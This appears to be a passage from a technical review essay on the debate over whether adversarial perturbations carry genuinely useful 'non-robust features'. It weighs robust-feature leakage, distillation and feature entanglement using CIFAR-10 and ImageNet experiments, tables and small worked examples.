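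Turning the true rule by a full 180° swaps its labels. Every rule between the teacher's 36° and this 180° also fits all the training labels, and its clean accuracy is 1 minus the angle divided by 180°:

| Student's rule | Turned by | Accuracy on the teacher's errors | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's boundary | 36° | 100% | 80% |
| Halfway between the two | 108° | 100% | 40% |
| The truth with labels swapped | 180° | 100% | 0% |

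The wedges are symmetrical about the halfway rule, so an ordinary linear student with no preference either way would learn that rule and score 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is awkward for the distillation view because the labels contain information about the teacher but fit the opposite of the truth just as well. Something else has to make the student favour the teacher.

With ten classes, knowing that an image shows a cat isn't enough to predict the teacher's wrong label, because nine other labels remain. The teacher's rule predicts that label every time. The student could instead learn a cruder rule, the most common mistake for each class, and call most cats dogs and most dogs cats. But it would then score close to zero on clean images. Wallace's student scored 49.7%, so it had mostly learned something closer to the teacher's own rule.

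The fixed-label set brings the ambiguity back because the wrong label is always the next class in the order. Both the teacher's rule and a shifted rule, "name the true class, then move on by one", fit all the training labels. Ilyas and colleagues measured 43.7% clean accuracy, which shows that their student often followed the teacher's rule rather than the shifted one. But labels that agree with the teacher are not enough to make a student copy it, because the result also depends on the perturbations. Nakkiran built a fixed-label set from perturbations that fooled the teacher 99.3% of the time but hardly ever fooled other networks, and his student scored 2.8% on clean images, almost what the shifted rule alone would give.

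Researchers have since asked a similar question about language models. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, and developers often train a student on a teacher's traces after removing those that end in a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on the rejected traces instead. They had a small model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students trained only on the incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the correct ones, averaged over several mathematics tests.

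These students learned more than the wrong answers. One improved by 21.5 percentage points over its untrained state when tested on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on, compared with 23.3 points for the same model trained on correct traces. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a larger student, which scored 50.28% after training on incorrect traces only, 53.53% on correct traces only and 50.02% on both. The parallel with images is loose because a trace contains hundreds or thousands of words and may be mostly sound reasoning with one mistake, whereas a CIFAR-10 student gets one wrong label per image.

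### From mistakes to adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues used a fully trained teacher, which makes few natural mistakes on its training images. PGD induces mistakes on the rest, and it rarely fails. In Nakkiran's replication, with a budget of 2.5, it succeeded on 99.9% of images. Nearly every image in a relabelled set therefore has the label the teacher would give it, as in Wallace's sets. Nearly all of these labels are wrong, except for the tenth of the random-label set where the label drawn was the image's own class.

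Wallace illustrated the step from natural mistakes to adversarial ones with a two-dimensional example. He placed 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network misclassified them. He trained a new network only on the moved points, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, and its decision boundary loosely resembled the first network's.

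Because the labels were random, the student could not have learned a pattern that would hold for new points. It recovered the boundary that the teacher had drawn to memorise the 32 random labels. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, it is hard to tell whether a student has copied the teacher or learned genuine features of the classes. The random labels also left no simple true rule for the student to learn in swapped form, which may be why it did better than the linear student in the example above.

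However, this evidence is weak. Guessing would get 16 of the 32 points right on average, and 23 or more about once in a hundred tries, so luck is unlikely, but a single small demonstration can't rule it out. The perturbations were also large relative to the spacing between points. With 32 points in the square, a typical point's nearest neighbour is only about 0.1 away, so a move of 0.12 can put a point among its neighbours. In the image experiments, by contrast, a perturbed cat still looks like the same cat and nothing like a ship.

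Wallace concludes from these results that training on mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of learning from prediction errors, and that the perturbations are "not necessary to enable learning". In their overview of the exchange, Engstrom and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that his experiments are analogous to the original ones.

Wallace's conclusion is right about learning from errors in general, since the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST students learned without any perturbations. But this does not show that the relabelled sets would still work without their perturbations. In the random-label set, the labels were drawn at random, and the teacher predicts them only because PGD changed the images. Without the perturbations, the student would have ordinary photographs with random labels, from which it could learn nothing about the classes or the teacher. The student gets its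 information about the teacher from the labels in Wallace's experiments, but from the perturbations in the random-label set.

The distillation view also doesn't identify the patterns that the student uses to copy the teacher. They could be visible features that leaked into the perturbations, invisible features that do correlate with the classes, or peculiarities of one network. Engstrom and colleagues can therefore reply that they had already proposed that the student copies the teacher's features.

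## How much of the clean accuracy each mechanism accounts for

A student can learn from faint robust features and from a teacher's wrong answers, but that does not show how much each contributes to the 63.3% on the random-label set. The best-known estimate for leakage is Goh's "23.5% (out of 88%)". The 23.5% is the test accuracy of his linear classifier, not the share of the student's learning that robust features explain. Calculating that share requires dividing 23.5% by the student's own accuracy, and 88% does not fit the dataset he used.

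### Which total to divide by

Goh's training and test images both came from CIFAR-10, for which the correct total is 63.3%. He does not explain where his 88% comes from, but Ilyas and colleagues report two other scores that round to it. One student reached 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Another reached 87.68% on CIFAR-10, but Ilyas and colleagues made its training set differently, using the filtering method from their companion experiment with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They list 1,000 steps of size 0.1 for this procedure and no perturbation budget, so 87.68% does not measure what a network can learn from perturbations of 0.5.

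| Total accuracy | 23.5% divided by the total | After subtracting 10 points for chance from both |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3% | 37% | 25% |
| 88% | 27% | 17% |

The top row gives the better comparison because both of its scores come from CIFAR-10 random-label training and the same test images. Its 25% figure is more informative than its 37% figure because it subtracts the roughly 10% that a classifier would score by chance. Applying the same correction to the 88% figure assumes ten equally common classes, which Restricted ImageNet does not have.

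Other researchers have obtained totals close to 63.3%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% for a replication, and Park and colleagues reached 64.3% with a smaller network and a budget of 1.0. If the 23.5% stayed the same, either total would change the 37% ratio by less than a percentage point. But Springer and colleagues' student scored only 46.8%, which would raise the ratio to 50%.

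### Why a ratio of accuracies is not a share

Even the 25% is not the fraction of the student's accuracy that leakage caused, because accuracies from separate sets of features do not add up. Take the earlier two-class example, in which a robust feature has class averages of +0.6 and −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 within each class. Alone, it classifies 77.3% of clean images correctly. Suppose that the student also has a non-robust feature that is just as informative, and that the two vary independently within each class. The best rule adds them together, and its accuracy is

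accuracy = Φ( √(s₁² + s₂²) ), (5)

where s is the size of a feature's class average divided by its standard deviation, here 0.75 for both, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The result is 85.6%. Chance is 50%, so each feature is worth 27.3 points alone, while the pair is worth 35.6. Dividing one by the other gives each feature a "share" of 77%, and the two shares sum to 153%.

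Features can also overlap. If the non-robust feature carried exactly the same information as the robust one, adding it would not improve the accuracy, and each would have a share of 100%.

Another measure of the robust feature's contribution is the accuracy the student would lose without it. The student would lose 8.2 points, or 23% of the total, if the features were independent, and nothing if they overlapped completely. The robust feature scores 77.3% alone in both cases, so the loss cannot be inferred from that score. Goh measured only the accuracy of robust features alone. Measuring the loss would require removing the leaked robust features from the training images and retraining the student, and no known method removes them cleanly.

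Springer and colleagues came closer to measuring which features a student uses. On test images rebuilt from robust features, their random-label student retained 11.4 to 13.4 of its 36.8 percentage points of accuracy above chance (31% to 36%). This share is also approximate. The rebuilt images differ from ordinary photographs, which may have lowered the score for reasons unrelated to leakage, and non-robust features that respond to parts of visible patterns may have raised it.

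### What could move the 23.5%

Goh does not report how well his ten linear scores classify photographs when every training label is correct, and how far non-linear robust features might raise the figure depends partly on that accuracy. If the scores reached 40%, these features could provide 30 points above chance, and his classifier would have gained 13.5 of them, or nearly half, from the leak. If a classifier gained a similar proportion of what a better set of robust features could provide, the leak would account for far more than 13.5 points.

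Goh certified features at a radius of 0.25, but the budget was 0.5, which could lower the estimate. Doubling the radius doubles a linear feature's worst-case loss of correlation, so a feature that is robust at 0.25 is also robust at 0.5 only if the attack at 0.25 removes less than half of its clean correlation. Under Goh's first specification, a feature counts as robust even if that attack removes all of it. One cannot say how many of the ten features were robust at 0.5 without knowing how much correlation each keeps at 0.25.

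Features from a deep robust network would probably suffer less from this problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools a CIFAR-10 network when the direction comes from other networks trained the same way. Such a perturbation must change features that the networks share. The average L2 size was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. A budget of 0.5 is therefore typically enough to reverse an ordinary network's features but covers only about 31% of the distance needed for a robust network, which favors leakage.

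Goh's test also lacks a control, such as the same linear classifier trained on unperturbed images with random labels, where nothing has leaked. Its expected accuracy would be 10%, but a single run could land a few points away from that. The classifier would fit its weights to noise, and some of them could happen to agree with the true classes. Chance is unlikely to produce the 13.5 points above 10%, but it makes the 23.5% less precise than it looks.

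### A robust teacher as a second gauge

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary deep network on a random-label set built with a robust teacher, which gives an estimate that does not depend on ten linear features. This student reached 25.2% accuracy, or 15.2 points above chance, which is 29% of the 53.3 points that the student of an ordinary teacher gained. That share is close to the 25% from Goh's test, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the two training sets came from PGD attacks on different networks, and the robust teacher's perturbations may leak less than the ordinary teacher's.

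Images perturbed against a robust teacher probably leak more robust features than images perturbed against an ordinary one. A robust teacher relies mainly on robust features, so PGD mostly changes those, whereas an ordinary teacher also uses non-robust features, which are easier to change. A perturbation of fixed length that aligns closely with one feature must align less with others at right angles to it. If its cosine with one feature's weight vector is 0.9, its cosine with any orthogonal feature is at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The robust teacher's student also had little to learn from besides the leak, while the original set contained strong non-robust signals that a student could use instead.

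In another respect, 25.2% is too low, because it was measured at the end of training, after the student's accuracy had fallen. The student may have learned the leaked features early and then memorised the labels of individual images, which would explain the decline. Its best accuracy during training would be a fairer measure of how much it could learn from the leak.

### Deep robust features and universal perturbations

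In Park and colleagues' test with universal perturbations, fixed features from a deep robust network reached 22.3%, compared with 36.9% and 35.0% for ordinary networks of the same design. These results should be compared with the 26.5% that students trained from scratch scored on universal perturbations under the same per-pixel limit, not with the paper's headline 23.2%, which comes from perturbations with an L2 budget of 6.0. On standard perturbations, students scored 78.7% under the per-pixel limit and 74.5% under the L2 budget, so the gap between standard and universal perturbations is about the same in both cases.

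We can't find the share of the student's accuracy that robust features explain by dividing 22.3% by 26.5%, which gives 84%. The same calculation for ordinary features gives 139%, and a share can't exceed 100%. The result is that high because features learned in advance have an advantage.

Comparing kinds of features gives more sensible numbers. Robust features gained 12.3 points above chance, about half the 25.0 points gained by ordinary features from a network with a different random start. They gained three quarters as much as features from VGG16, an ordinary network with a different architecture. Network quality alone does not explain the difference, since on the same ten classes Park and colleagues' robust networks scored about 87% on clean images and their ordinary network 95.7%, a much smaller gap in proportion.

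Half may still be too high an estimate for leakage in the strict sense. Goh could prove that his linear features were robust, but adversarial training only encourages a deep network to produce stable outputs. The network's second-to-last layer can contain fragile activations that the final layer gives little weight. A new linear classifier on top of that layer could use them, in which case the 22.3% would include some non-robust signal.

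The way Park and colleagues selected images could also have linked visible features to the new labels. A universal perturbation fails on some pictures, so they kept only the perturbed pictures that the network assigned to the target class. They ensured that the original and new classes were unrelated overall, and cut the comparison set to the same size. But a perturbation towards "cat" presumably succeeds more often on dogs that already look a little like cats. Selecting those dogs would link catlike features to the label "cat" even if the perturbation added none, much as the mistakes in Wallace's training set did. Some of the 22.3% may therefore come from this selection rather than from leakage through the perturbation.

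The 22.3% can be consistent with their scaling test, in which a robust network did not respond to amplified universal perturbations, because the two tests measure different things. The scaling test measures how often the network's existing final layer switches to the target class, and the published curves cover only L2 perturbations toward one target, "bird". The linear classifier learns a new final layer and can use a small average correlation across thousands of images. A weak leak could therefore raise the linear classifier's accuracy without changing the robust network's prediction.

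Park and colleagues checked that the robust network could respond to some universal perturbations. They computed one against the robust network itself, with a length of 30 instead of 6, and it changed the network's predictions. It also fooled an ordinary network, even when scaled down. They call scaling a simpler proxy because they had no way to control the robust and non-robust content of an image separately.

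Another of their experiments suggests that visible traces don't account for most of the student's accuracy. The researchers varied the number of images that share a perturbation, using an L2 budget of 6.0. The student scored 74.5% when each image had its own perturbation, 34.3% when 16 images shared one, and 19.1% when 256 did. Over the same range the patterns became easier to recognise, though this was obvious only from about 64 images upwards. If the student had learned mostly from recognisable shapes, its accuracy should have risen as they became clearer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the training settings for their main experiments but fixed them for the shared perturbations, though a fall of 55 points is too large for that alone to explain.

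None of these results gives a percentage for the original experiment. The robust features' 12.3 points and the 68.7 points that a student gained from standard perturbations come from different training sets, so dividing one by the other to get 18% would have the same fault as dividing Goh's 23.5% by 88%. The missing measurement is the accuracy on clean images of a linear classifier trained on a deep robust network's features for the original random-label set. It would be simple to make, but no published result seems to exist for standard perturbations.

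Most later work addresses a different question. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures how far a perturbation changes the combined output of four networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random initialisation. It then divides this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.10, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 therefore changed features that the networks shared. Either robust or non-robust features could produce this result, so the measure does not estimate leakage.

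### How closely students match their teachers

The obvious calculation for distillation is to divide the student's accuracy by the teacher's. The table gives this ratio for experiments by Wallace, by Ilyas and colleagues, and by Park and colleagues. Chance accuracy is about 10% in all of them.

| Training set | Student | Teacher | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with the teacher's mistakes as labels | 49.7% | 63.1% | 79% | 75% |
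| Pictures of clothes with digit labels | 94.5% | 99.1% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 random-label set | 63.3% | 95.3% | 66% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 fixed-label set | 43.7% | 95.3% | 46% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 random-label set, robust teacher | 25.2% | 90.8% | 28% | 19% |
| ImageNet subset, standard perturbations | 74.5% | 95.7% | 78% | 75% |
| ImageNet subset, universal perturbations | 23.2% | 95.7% | 24% | 15% |

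The ratio shows how much of its teacher's accuracy a student reaches by learning from a given training set. Wallace's student came closer to its teacher than either of Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students with an ordinary teacher, although it trained on fewer than 19,000 images and they trained on 50,000. However, its teacher was only half-trained, so the teacher's accuracy was easier to match. Ilyas and colleagues' random-label student was 13.6 points more accurate than Wallace's.

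A high ratio of student to teacher accuracy is not evidence of copying, because a new network trained on the original images and labels would have a ratio near 100% without learning anything from the teacher. A ratio of 66% means that the student reached about two thirds of the teacher's accuracy, not that distillation explains 66% of the student's accuracy.

Wallace reports only accuracies, which also don't show whether the teacher and student get the same images right. Both could be right on anywhere from 12.8% to 49.7% of the test images. If the student had copied the teacher, it should repeat many of the teacher's mistakes on the 36.9% of images the teacher gets wrong. Because some images are hard for every network, it should also repeat those mistakes more often than a separately trained network does.

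The two ImageNet rows show how much the result depends on the perturbations. In both cases, the teacher had the same accuracy, the image sets were the same size, and every label matched the teacher's answer. One student scored 74.5% and the other 23.2%, though they should have scored about the same if matching labels were enough to transfer the teacher's knowledge.

With a robust teacher, by contrast, the perturbations seldom changed the teacher's answer, so most labels did not match it. The student still scored 15.2 points above chance. Since it can't have done so mainly by learning the teacher's answers, the perturbations themselves must have carried the information, as in the leakage account.

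Wallace's experiment is the opposite case. It used no perturbations, all the labels came from the teacher, and the student gained 39.7 points. Adding the 15.2 points gives 54.9, close to the 53.3 that the original random-label student gained. This is a coincidence, because the three students learned from different teachers and training sets, and the original student may have learned the same features through both its labels and its perturbations.

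## Whether fixed relabelling rules out leakage

Engstrom and colleagues accept that robust features can leak into the random-label set, but argue that the fixed-label set controls for this. In the fixed-label set, visible features point to the wrong class and should only lower a student's clean accuracy, so the 43.7% clean accuracy has to come from something else. A short proof supports this for two classes.

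### The sign reversal

With two classes, the fixed rule gives every image the opposite label, t = −y. Take a linear feature f(x) = w·x whose clean correlation with the true label is ρ. Before the perturbation, its correlation with the new label is −ρ. PGD can raise this by at most ε · |w|, so

E[ t · f(x + δ) ] ≤ −ρ + ε · |w|. (6)

The right-hand side is the negative of ρ − ε · |w|, the feature's correlation with the true label under the worst attack. For a robust feature, that correlation is positive, so the feature's correlation with the new label must be negative, whatever perturbation PGD finds within the budget.

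In the earlier worked example, a leaked correlation of +0.05 under random labels let a one-feature student classify 77% of clean images correctly. With fixed labels, the correlation starts at −0.6 and the same perturbation raises it to −0.55, so the student learns the opposite sign and classifies 23% correctly.

The proof does not assume that f is linear. For any function f, t · f(x + δ) equals −y · f(x + δ), and PGD cannot push y · f(x + δ) below its minimum over the perturbation budget. Every γ-robust feature therefore has a correlation of at most −γ with the new label. The only condition is that robustness is defined with the same budget as the attack.

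Fixed labels also work against non-robust features. The earlier example feature, with usefulness 0.2 and a largest shift of 0.5, starts with a correlation of −0.2, which turns positive only if the perturbation has a cosine above 0.4 with the feature's weights. Non-robust features that PGD moved less than this also mislead the student, so the 43.7% probably understates how much a student could learn from non-robust features.

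### Ten classes

Engstrom and colleagues' claim that robust features "cannot be flipped to correlate with the newly assigned (wrong) label" is not strictly true with ten classes. Suppose a feature has an overall mean of zero and averages m over cats. It then averages −m/9 over the other nine classes. If we score "cat" as +1 and every other label as −1, the feature's correlation with the true label is ρ = 0.2m.

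In the fixed-label set, the images labelled "cat" are birds. If birds score about the same on the feature as the average non-cat, its correlation with the new "cat" label starts at only −ρ/9. The bound then becomes −ρ/9 + ε · |w|, which can be positive even for a robust feature.

For example, let m be 1.8 and the largest shift 0.3. The clean correlation is 0.36, so the worst attack reduces it to 0.06 and the feature is robust. The feature's average on birds starts at −0.2, and PGD can raise it to +0.1 as it pushes the images towards "cat". The feature has then leaked, even though the labels are fixed.

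The argument still holds because the labels compete. The images labelled "deer" are cats, and they still average at least 1.5 on this feature. When a student that uses the feature is given a clean cat image, the feature will add far more to the score for "deer" than to the score for "cat". The shift would have to exceed 5m/9, or about 0.56m, for the feature to favour "cat", but a feature is no longer robust once its shift reaches 0.2m. A robust feature could favour the right label only if birds already scored at least 60% as high as cats. Cats and dogs may be that similar on some features, but the rule pairs each class with its neighbour in an arbitrary order, so paired classes should rarely be that similar.

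### What the students predicted

To see which rule the students had learned, Ilyas and colleagues tested them against both the shifted and the true labels. They also repeated the experiment with a robust teacher. The table adds the random-label scores for comparison.

| Teacher | Random-label student, clean accuracy | Fixed-label student, clean accuracy | Fixed-label student, shifted-label accuracy |
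|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With an ordinary teacher, the fixed-label student predicted the true class far more often than the next class. The visible rule still had some influence, since the next class received 16.2% of all predictions and would have received only 6.3% if the student had spread its wrong answers evenly.

About 40% of the student's predictions matched neither rule. This can happen because the visible content and the perturbation always agreed on the label during training, while on a clean test image the two kinds of evidence point to different classes. The student never had to learn how to resolve such a conflict, so it can predict a third class.

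The robust-teacher experiment is the control for leakage. It keeps the photographs, the relabelling rule and the budget, and changes only the network that PGD attacks. Attacking a robust teacher probably leaks more robust features, so if leaked features can produce clean accuracy despite the fixed labels, that accuracy should appear here. The student mostly learned the visible rule, and its clean accuracy fell below chance.

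The 5.8% can be explained without any leakage. The student gave neither the next class nor any other consistent answer on 34.5% of the test images, and spreading those predictions evenly would put 3.8% on the true class. Ordinary confusions could easily account for the other two percentage points, since a student that mistakes a deer for a cat and then applies the shifted rule will answer "deer". Goh's 6.81% can be explained the same way. If his classifier, which had only robust features, followed the shifted rule on 40% of images, an even spread of the rest would put 6.7% on the true class.

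Clean accuracy is about 19.5 points lower with fixed labels than with random ones for both teachers. This gap combines the loss of any leaked signal with the harm from a strong, misleading visible rule that fixed labels add, which competes with whatever the model learns from the perturbations. The training settings also differed, so the gap does not isolate the contribution of leakage.

Engstrom and colleagues go further and treat the 43.7% and 16.2% as a measure of how strongly models prefer non-robust features to robust ones. That claim does not hold generally, because the preference depends on the set-up. When Nakkiran used ordinary PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, his student scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. Springer and colleagues used L2 perturbations and a ResNet-50, as in the original, but their fixed-label student scored only 21.9% on clean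 CIFAR-10 images. These lower scores do not undermine the case against leakage, which requires only that clean accuracy be well above what the visible rule would give.

### Robust features in combination

The sign reversal applies to one feature at a time. It also applies to any combination of robust features that is itself robust, since a combination is also a function of the image. But robust features can combine into a non-robust one.

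Suppose f₁ and f₂ have clean correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the true label, and an attack can shift either by at most 0.1. Both are robust. Suppose also that they nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98 between them. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and rescaling it to a variance of one gives a new feature,

g = (f₁ − f₂) / 0.2,

whose clean correlation is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. If the two weight vectors are about 74° apart, one perturbation within the budget can raise f₁ by 0.06 and lower f₂ by 0.06. This shifts g by 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than its clean correlation, so g is non-robust.

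On the fixed-label set this perturbation produces the following correlations with the new label:

| Feature | Before the perturbation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| f₂ | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| g | −0.50 | +0.10 |

Both robust features still point to the wrong class, as (6) requires, but their difference now points to the right one. A student could learn something true about the classes from g, although it would also tend to learn the much stronger misleading signal in f₁ and f₂. Even a linear student can combine features this way, and a deep network can form many more such combinations.

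Whether this counts as leakage depends partly on definitions. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, g is a useful, non-robust feature, and a student that learns from it confirms their thesis. But g consists only of two robust features, both of which might be visible to people. The fixed-label result therefore shows that the student used something fragile, but not that it used something separate from what people see.

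No published experiment appears to test how much a student could learn from such combinations in the original fixed-label set. Goh used only ten linear scores. The robust-teacher control used a deep student that could combine features in any way, but a robust teacher has learned not to rely on fragile combinations, so attacking it would rarely push them in the right direction. A proper test would be to train a flexible classifier on a deep robust network's features, using images perturbed against an ordinary teacher, and measure the classifier's clean accuracy.

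The closest experiment is by Park and colleagues, who trained a classifier on deep robust features, but with random labels and universal perturbations. They also built a fixed-label set from universal perturbations, and students trained on it from scratch scored up to 19.1% on clean images, compared with 26.5% for random labels. This supports their view that leakage cannot explain the whole signal, at least for single robust features. But these students had access to the whole image, so we can't tell from the score whether they used combinations of robust features or something unrelated to them. If the researchers again kept only the images on which the perturbation succeeded, that selection may also have raised the score.

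Theory has not filled the gap either. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki's *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* studies a two-class problem in which each image gets its new label at random, which is the setting in which even a single robust feature can leak.

### Contaminated features

Goh's second comment describes another way a feature can be non-robust without containing invisible information about the classes. None of the truck-and-frog features he plotted was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he built some. One method adds up many fragile features that are almost useless alone but jointly predict the class. He considers this closest to what the original authors had in mind. The other method, which researchers in the debate call contamination, mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

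Suppose the robust part r has a clean correlation of 0.6 and a largest shift of 0.1, while the useless part u has a correlation of zero and a largest shift of 1. The two parts are uncorrelated and have orthogonal weight vectors. The mixture 0.8r + 0.6u has a clean correlation of 0.48, but an attack can lower it by about 0.61, so it counts as useful and non-robust. If real non-robust features were like this, an attack would exploit the model's sensitivity to the useless part, and all the information about the classes would be visible.

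Engstrom and colleagues reply that a student trained on such features would fail on the fixed-label set. PGD would use nearly all of the allowed perturbation on the useless part, leaving the robust part attached to the wrong label. In the example, the average product with the new label becomes about −0.59 for r and +0.99 for u, so a student that weights them accordingly learns to add u and subtract r. On clean test images, u is unrelated to the class and subtracting r lowers the score of the correct class, so the student does worse than chance. Real students did much better than chance. Goh finds it surprising that the experiment can distinguish two constructions that the definition does not.

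The reply assumes that the student can learn r and u separately. If the student could use only the fixed mixture, it would give the mixture a positive weight, because the mixture's correlation with the new label is about +0.13 after the attack. On clean images, the mixture's correlation with the true class is +0.48, so the student would generalise because of a visible feature, despite the fixed labels.

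A linear student can always separate the two parts, because it can set each pixel's weight freely. A deep network probably can too, at least for obvious visible features. In the robust-teacher control, a student given ordinary training learned to attach the visible content to the shifted labels and scored 65.5%. There may still be finer features that ordinary training always learns as a unit, but contamination would have to take this form to explain the 43.7%.

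### Entangled features

The entanglement hypothesis of Springer and colleagues is another account of fragile features. They call robust features Type A and divide non-robust features into two types. Type B features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while Type C features respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. They hypothesize that ordinary networks learn many Type B features.

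Unlike a contaminated feature, a Type B feature has an informative fragile part. PGD can attach the nose texture to the label "dog" in the fixed-label set, and the student will detect the same texture on real dogs in the test set. The fixed-label experiment therefore rules out most contaminated features but cannot distinguish Type B from Type C.

The test on images rebuilt from robust features is meant to show whether a fixed-label student uses Type B features. Type C features should be useless on these images, and Type A features should point to the wrong class, so a student without Type B features should score below chance. The CIFAR-10 student scored just above chance. The margin was larger on ImageNet-9, a version of Restricted ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The student there scored 38.3% on ordinary test images and 21.8% to 24.4% on rebuilt ones, and the researchers put chance at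 about 11.1%.

If the rebuilding left some Type C features in the images, the student should have done best on images rebuilt with the least robust network, which filters out the fewest fragile features. On CIFAR-10 it did worst on those images, scoring 11.1%, and on ImageNet-9 the network's robustness made little difference.

The ImageNet-9 baseline is less secure. A student that picks classes uniformly at random would score 11.1%, but Ilyas and colleagues' version of these nine classes consists mostly of dogs. Unless Springer and colleagues balanced the test images, a student that predicted "dog" more often than other classes would beat 11.1% without recognising anything. Springer and colleagues also rely on robust features always pointing to the wrong class, which the ten-class calculation supports only for individual features. The evidence makes entanglement plausible, but it doesn't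 show how much of the students' accuracy comes from Type B features.

Entanglement does not weaken the reply to the leakage objection. Type B features are non-robust by definition, so a student that learns them is doing what Ilyas and colleagues said it does. But entanglement does change how those features should be described, because a feature can be brittle and still make sense to people. A small perturbation can change the texture of a nose, yet people can recognise a nose. The original abstract's description of non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans" therefore draws an inference that does not follow. Park and colleagues reach a similar view from the recognisable shapes in universal perturbations, and suggest that networks are fragile partly because they use cues that are faint but still meaningful to people.

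*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) provides some evidence against entanglement. It compares features across four ways of training a network, including self-supervised methods, which learn from images without class labels. Robust features were as useful as natural ones throughout, while non-robust features obtained by attacking ordinary supervised classifiers became largely useless in self-supervised learning. The paper describes these non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If they were mostly pieces of noses and whiskers, we would expect them to be of some use in other kinds of training. However, a self-supervised network might ignore fine texture that helps a classifier, so the result doesn't refute entanglement.

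## Whether distillation is a rival explanation or a restatement

The fixed-label set answers Goh's objection better than it answers Wallace's. If students succeed by copying a teacher that classifies 95.3% of clean images correctly, they could do well whichever way the visible features point. Engstrom and colleagues reply that Wallace has restated their own hypothesis. Whether they are right depends on what the student copies, and on whether it can copy the teacher from only labels that match the teacher's answers.

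### Copying weights and copying features

A student could in principle copy its teacher by ending up with the same weights. Engstrom and colleagues rule this out because students with other architectures also learn from the relabelled sets. In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The weights of one architecture have no direct counterparts in another, so a student with a different architecture cannot end up with the teacher's weights or copy the teacher in any way that requires shared starting weights. Changing the student's architecture made no difference in their companion experiment either.

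This evidence is sound, but Wallace claimed that training on a teacher's errors lets a new model "somewhat recover the features of the original model", not that students copy weights. In distillation, teachers and students often have different architectures. Engstrom and colleagues say that if the student copies features rather than weights, that is "precisely our hypothesis too".

Among the five architectures, those fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also scored higher on clean images after training on the fixed-label set. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by the non-robust features that each architecture shares with the teacher. But the distillation view predicts the same pattern, since a network that tends to compute the same functions as the teacher should be easier to fool with the teacher's adversarial examples and better at copying the teacher.

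The students' modest scores are also consistent with copying. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates fidelity (how well a student matches its teacher's predictions) from generalisation (how well it predicts new data). Even with soft labels and enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly, students often made very different predictions from the teacher's. When teacher and student had the same design, this mismatch could make the student more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes later work that also found lower fidelity than expected, and no reliable link between higher fidelity and better generalisation. The 43.7% on the fixed-label set could therefore come from an imperfect copy of the teacher.

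The two hypotheses overlap because the original definition of a feature is broad enough to include each of the teacher's class scores, so a student that copies any part of the teacher's behaviour copies features by definition. They differ because Ilyas and colleagues also claim that the copied features are useful on natural images and that small perturbations can reverse them, while Wallace's account does not address robustness.

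Engstrom and colleagues also suggest that one could think of ordinary training as feature distillation from the people who labelled the images. If so, all learning from labels is distillation, and the term no longer helps explain learning from the relabelled sets in particular.

### A teacher with useless features

Engstrom and colleagues add that copying features makes a student accurate only if the features are good. If adversarial examples exploited only sensitivities unrelated to the classes, as in their World 1, the student would learn those sensitivities and generalise poorly.

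This is true if the student learns only what the perturbations change, but a teacher can have both useful and useless features. Suppose a two-class teacher predicts the sign of u + 10b. The feature u is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while b is useless and stays between −0.05 and 0.05 on natural images. The teacher is always right on clean images because 10b is too small to change the sign. An attacker gives each image a random target t, either +1 or −1, and shifts b by 0.2 in that direction, which makes the teacher predict t every time.

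A linear student trained on these images learns to use b, whose sign always matches the label, and gives no weight to u, which is unrelated to the label. On clean images the sign of b is unrelated to the class, so the student is right half the time. Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion holds here, even though the teacher is perfectly accurate and every training label matches the teacher's answer.

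But a student that could reconstruct the teacher's whole rule from those labels would score 100%, even though the perturbations changed only a useless feature. Engstrom and colleagues call this "the only potentially problematic explanation" of their results. In this strong form, distillation is a rival to their hypothesis, because the student could become accurate without the perturbations containing any useful features.

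Wallace's two-dimensional student did something like this when it partly recovered the boundary of a teacher that had only memorised random labels.

### The green background

Engstrom and colleagues argue that Wallace's students learn features too. A moderately accurate teacher might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A student trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs in the test set. Engstrom and colleagues extend this explanation to the student that learned digits from pictures of clothes.

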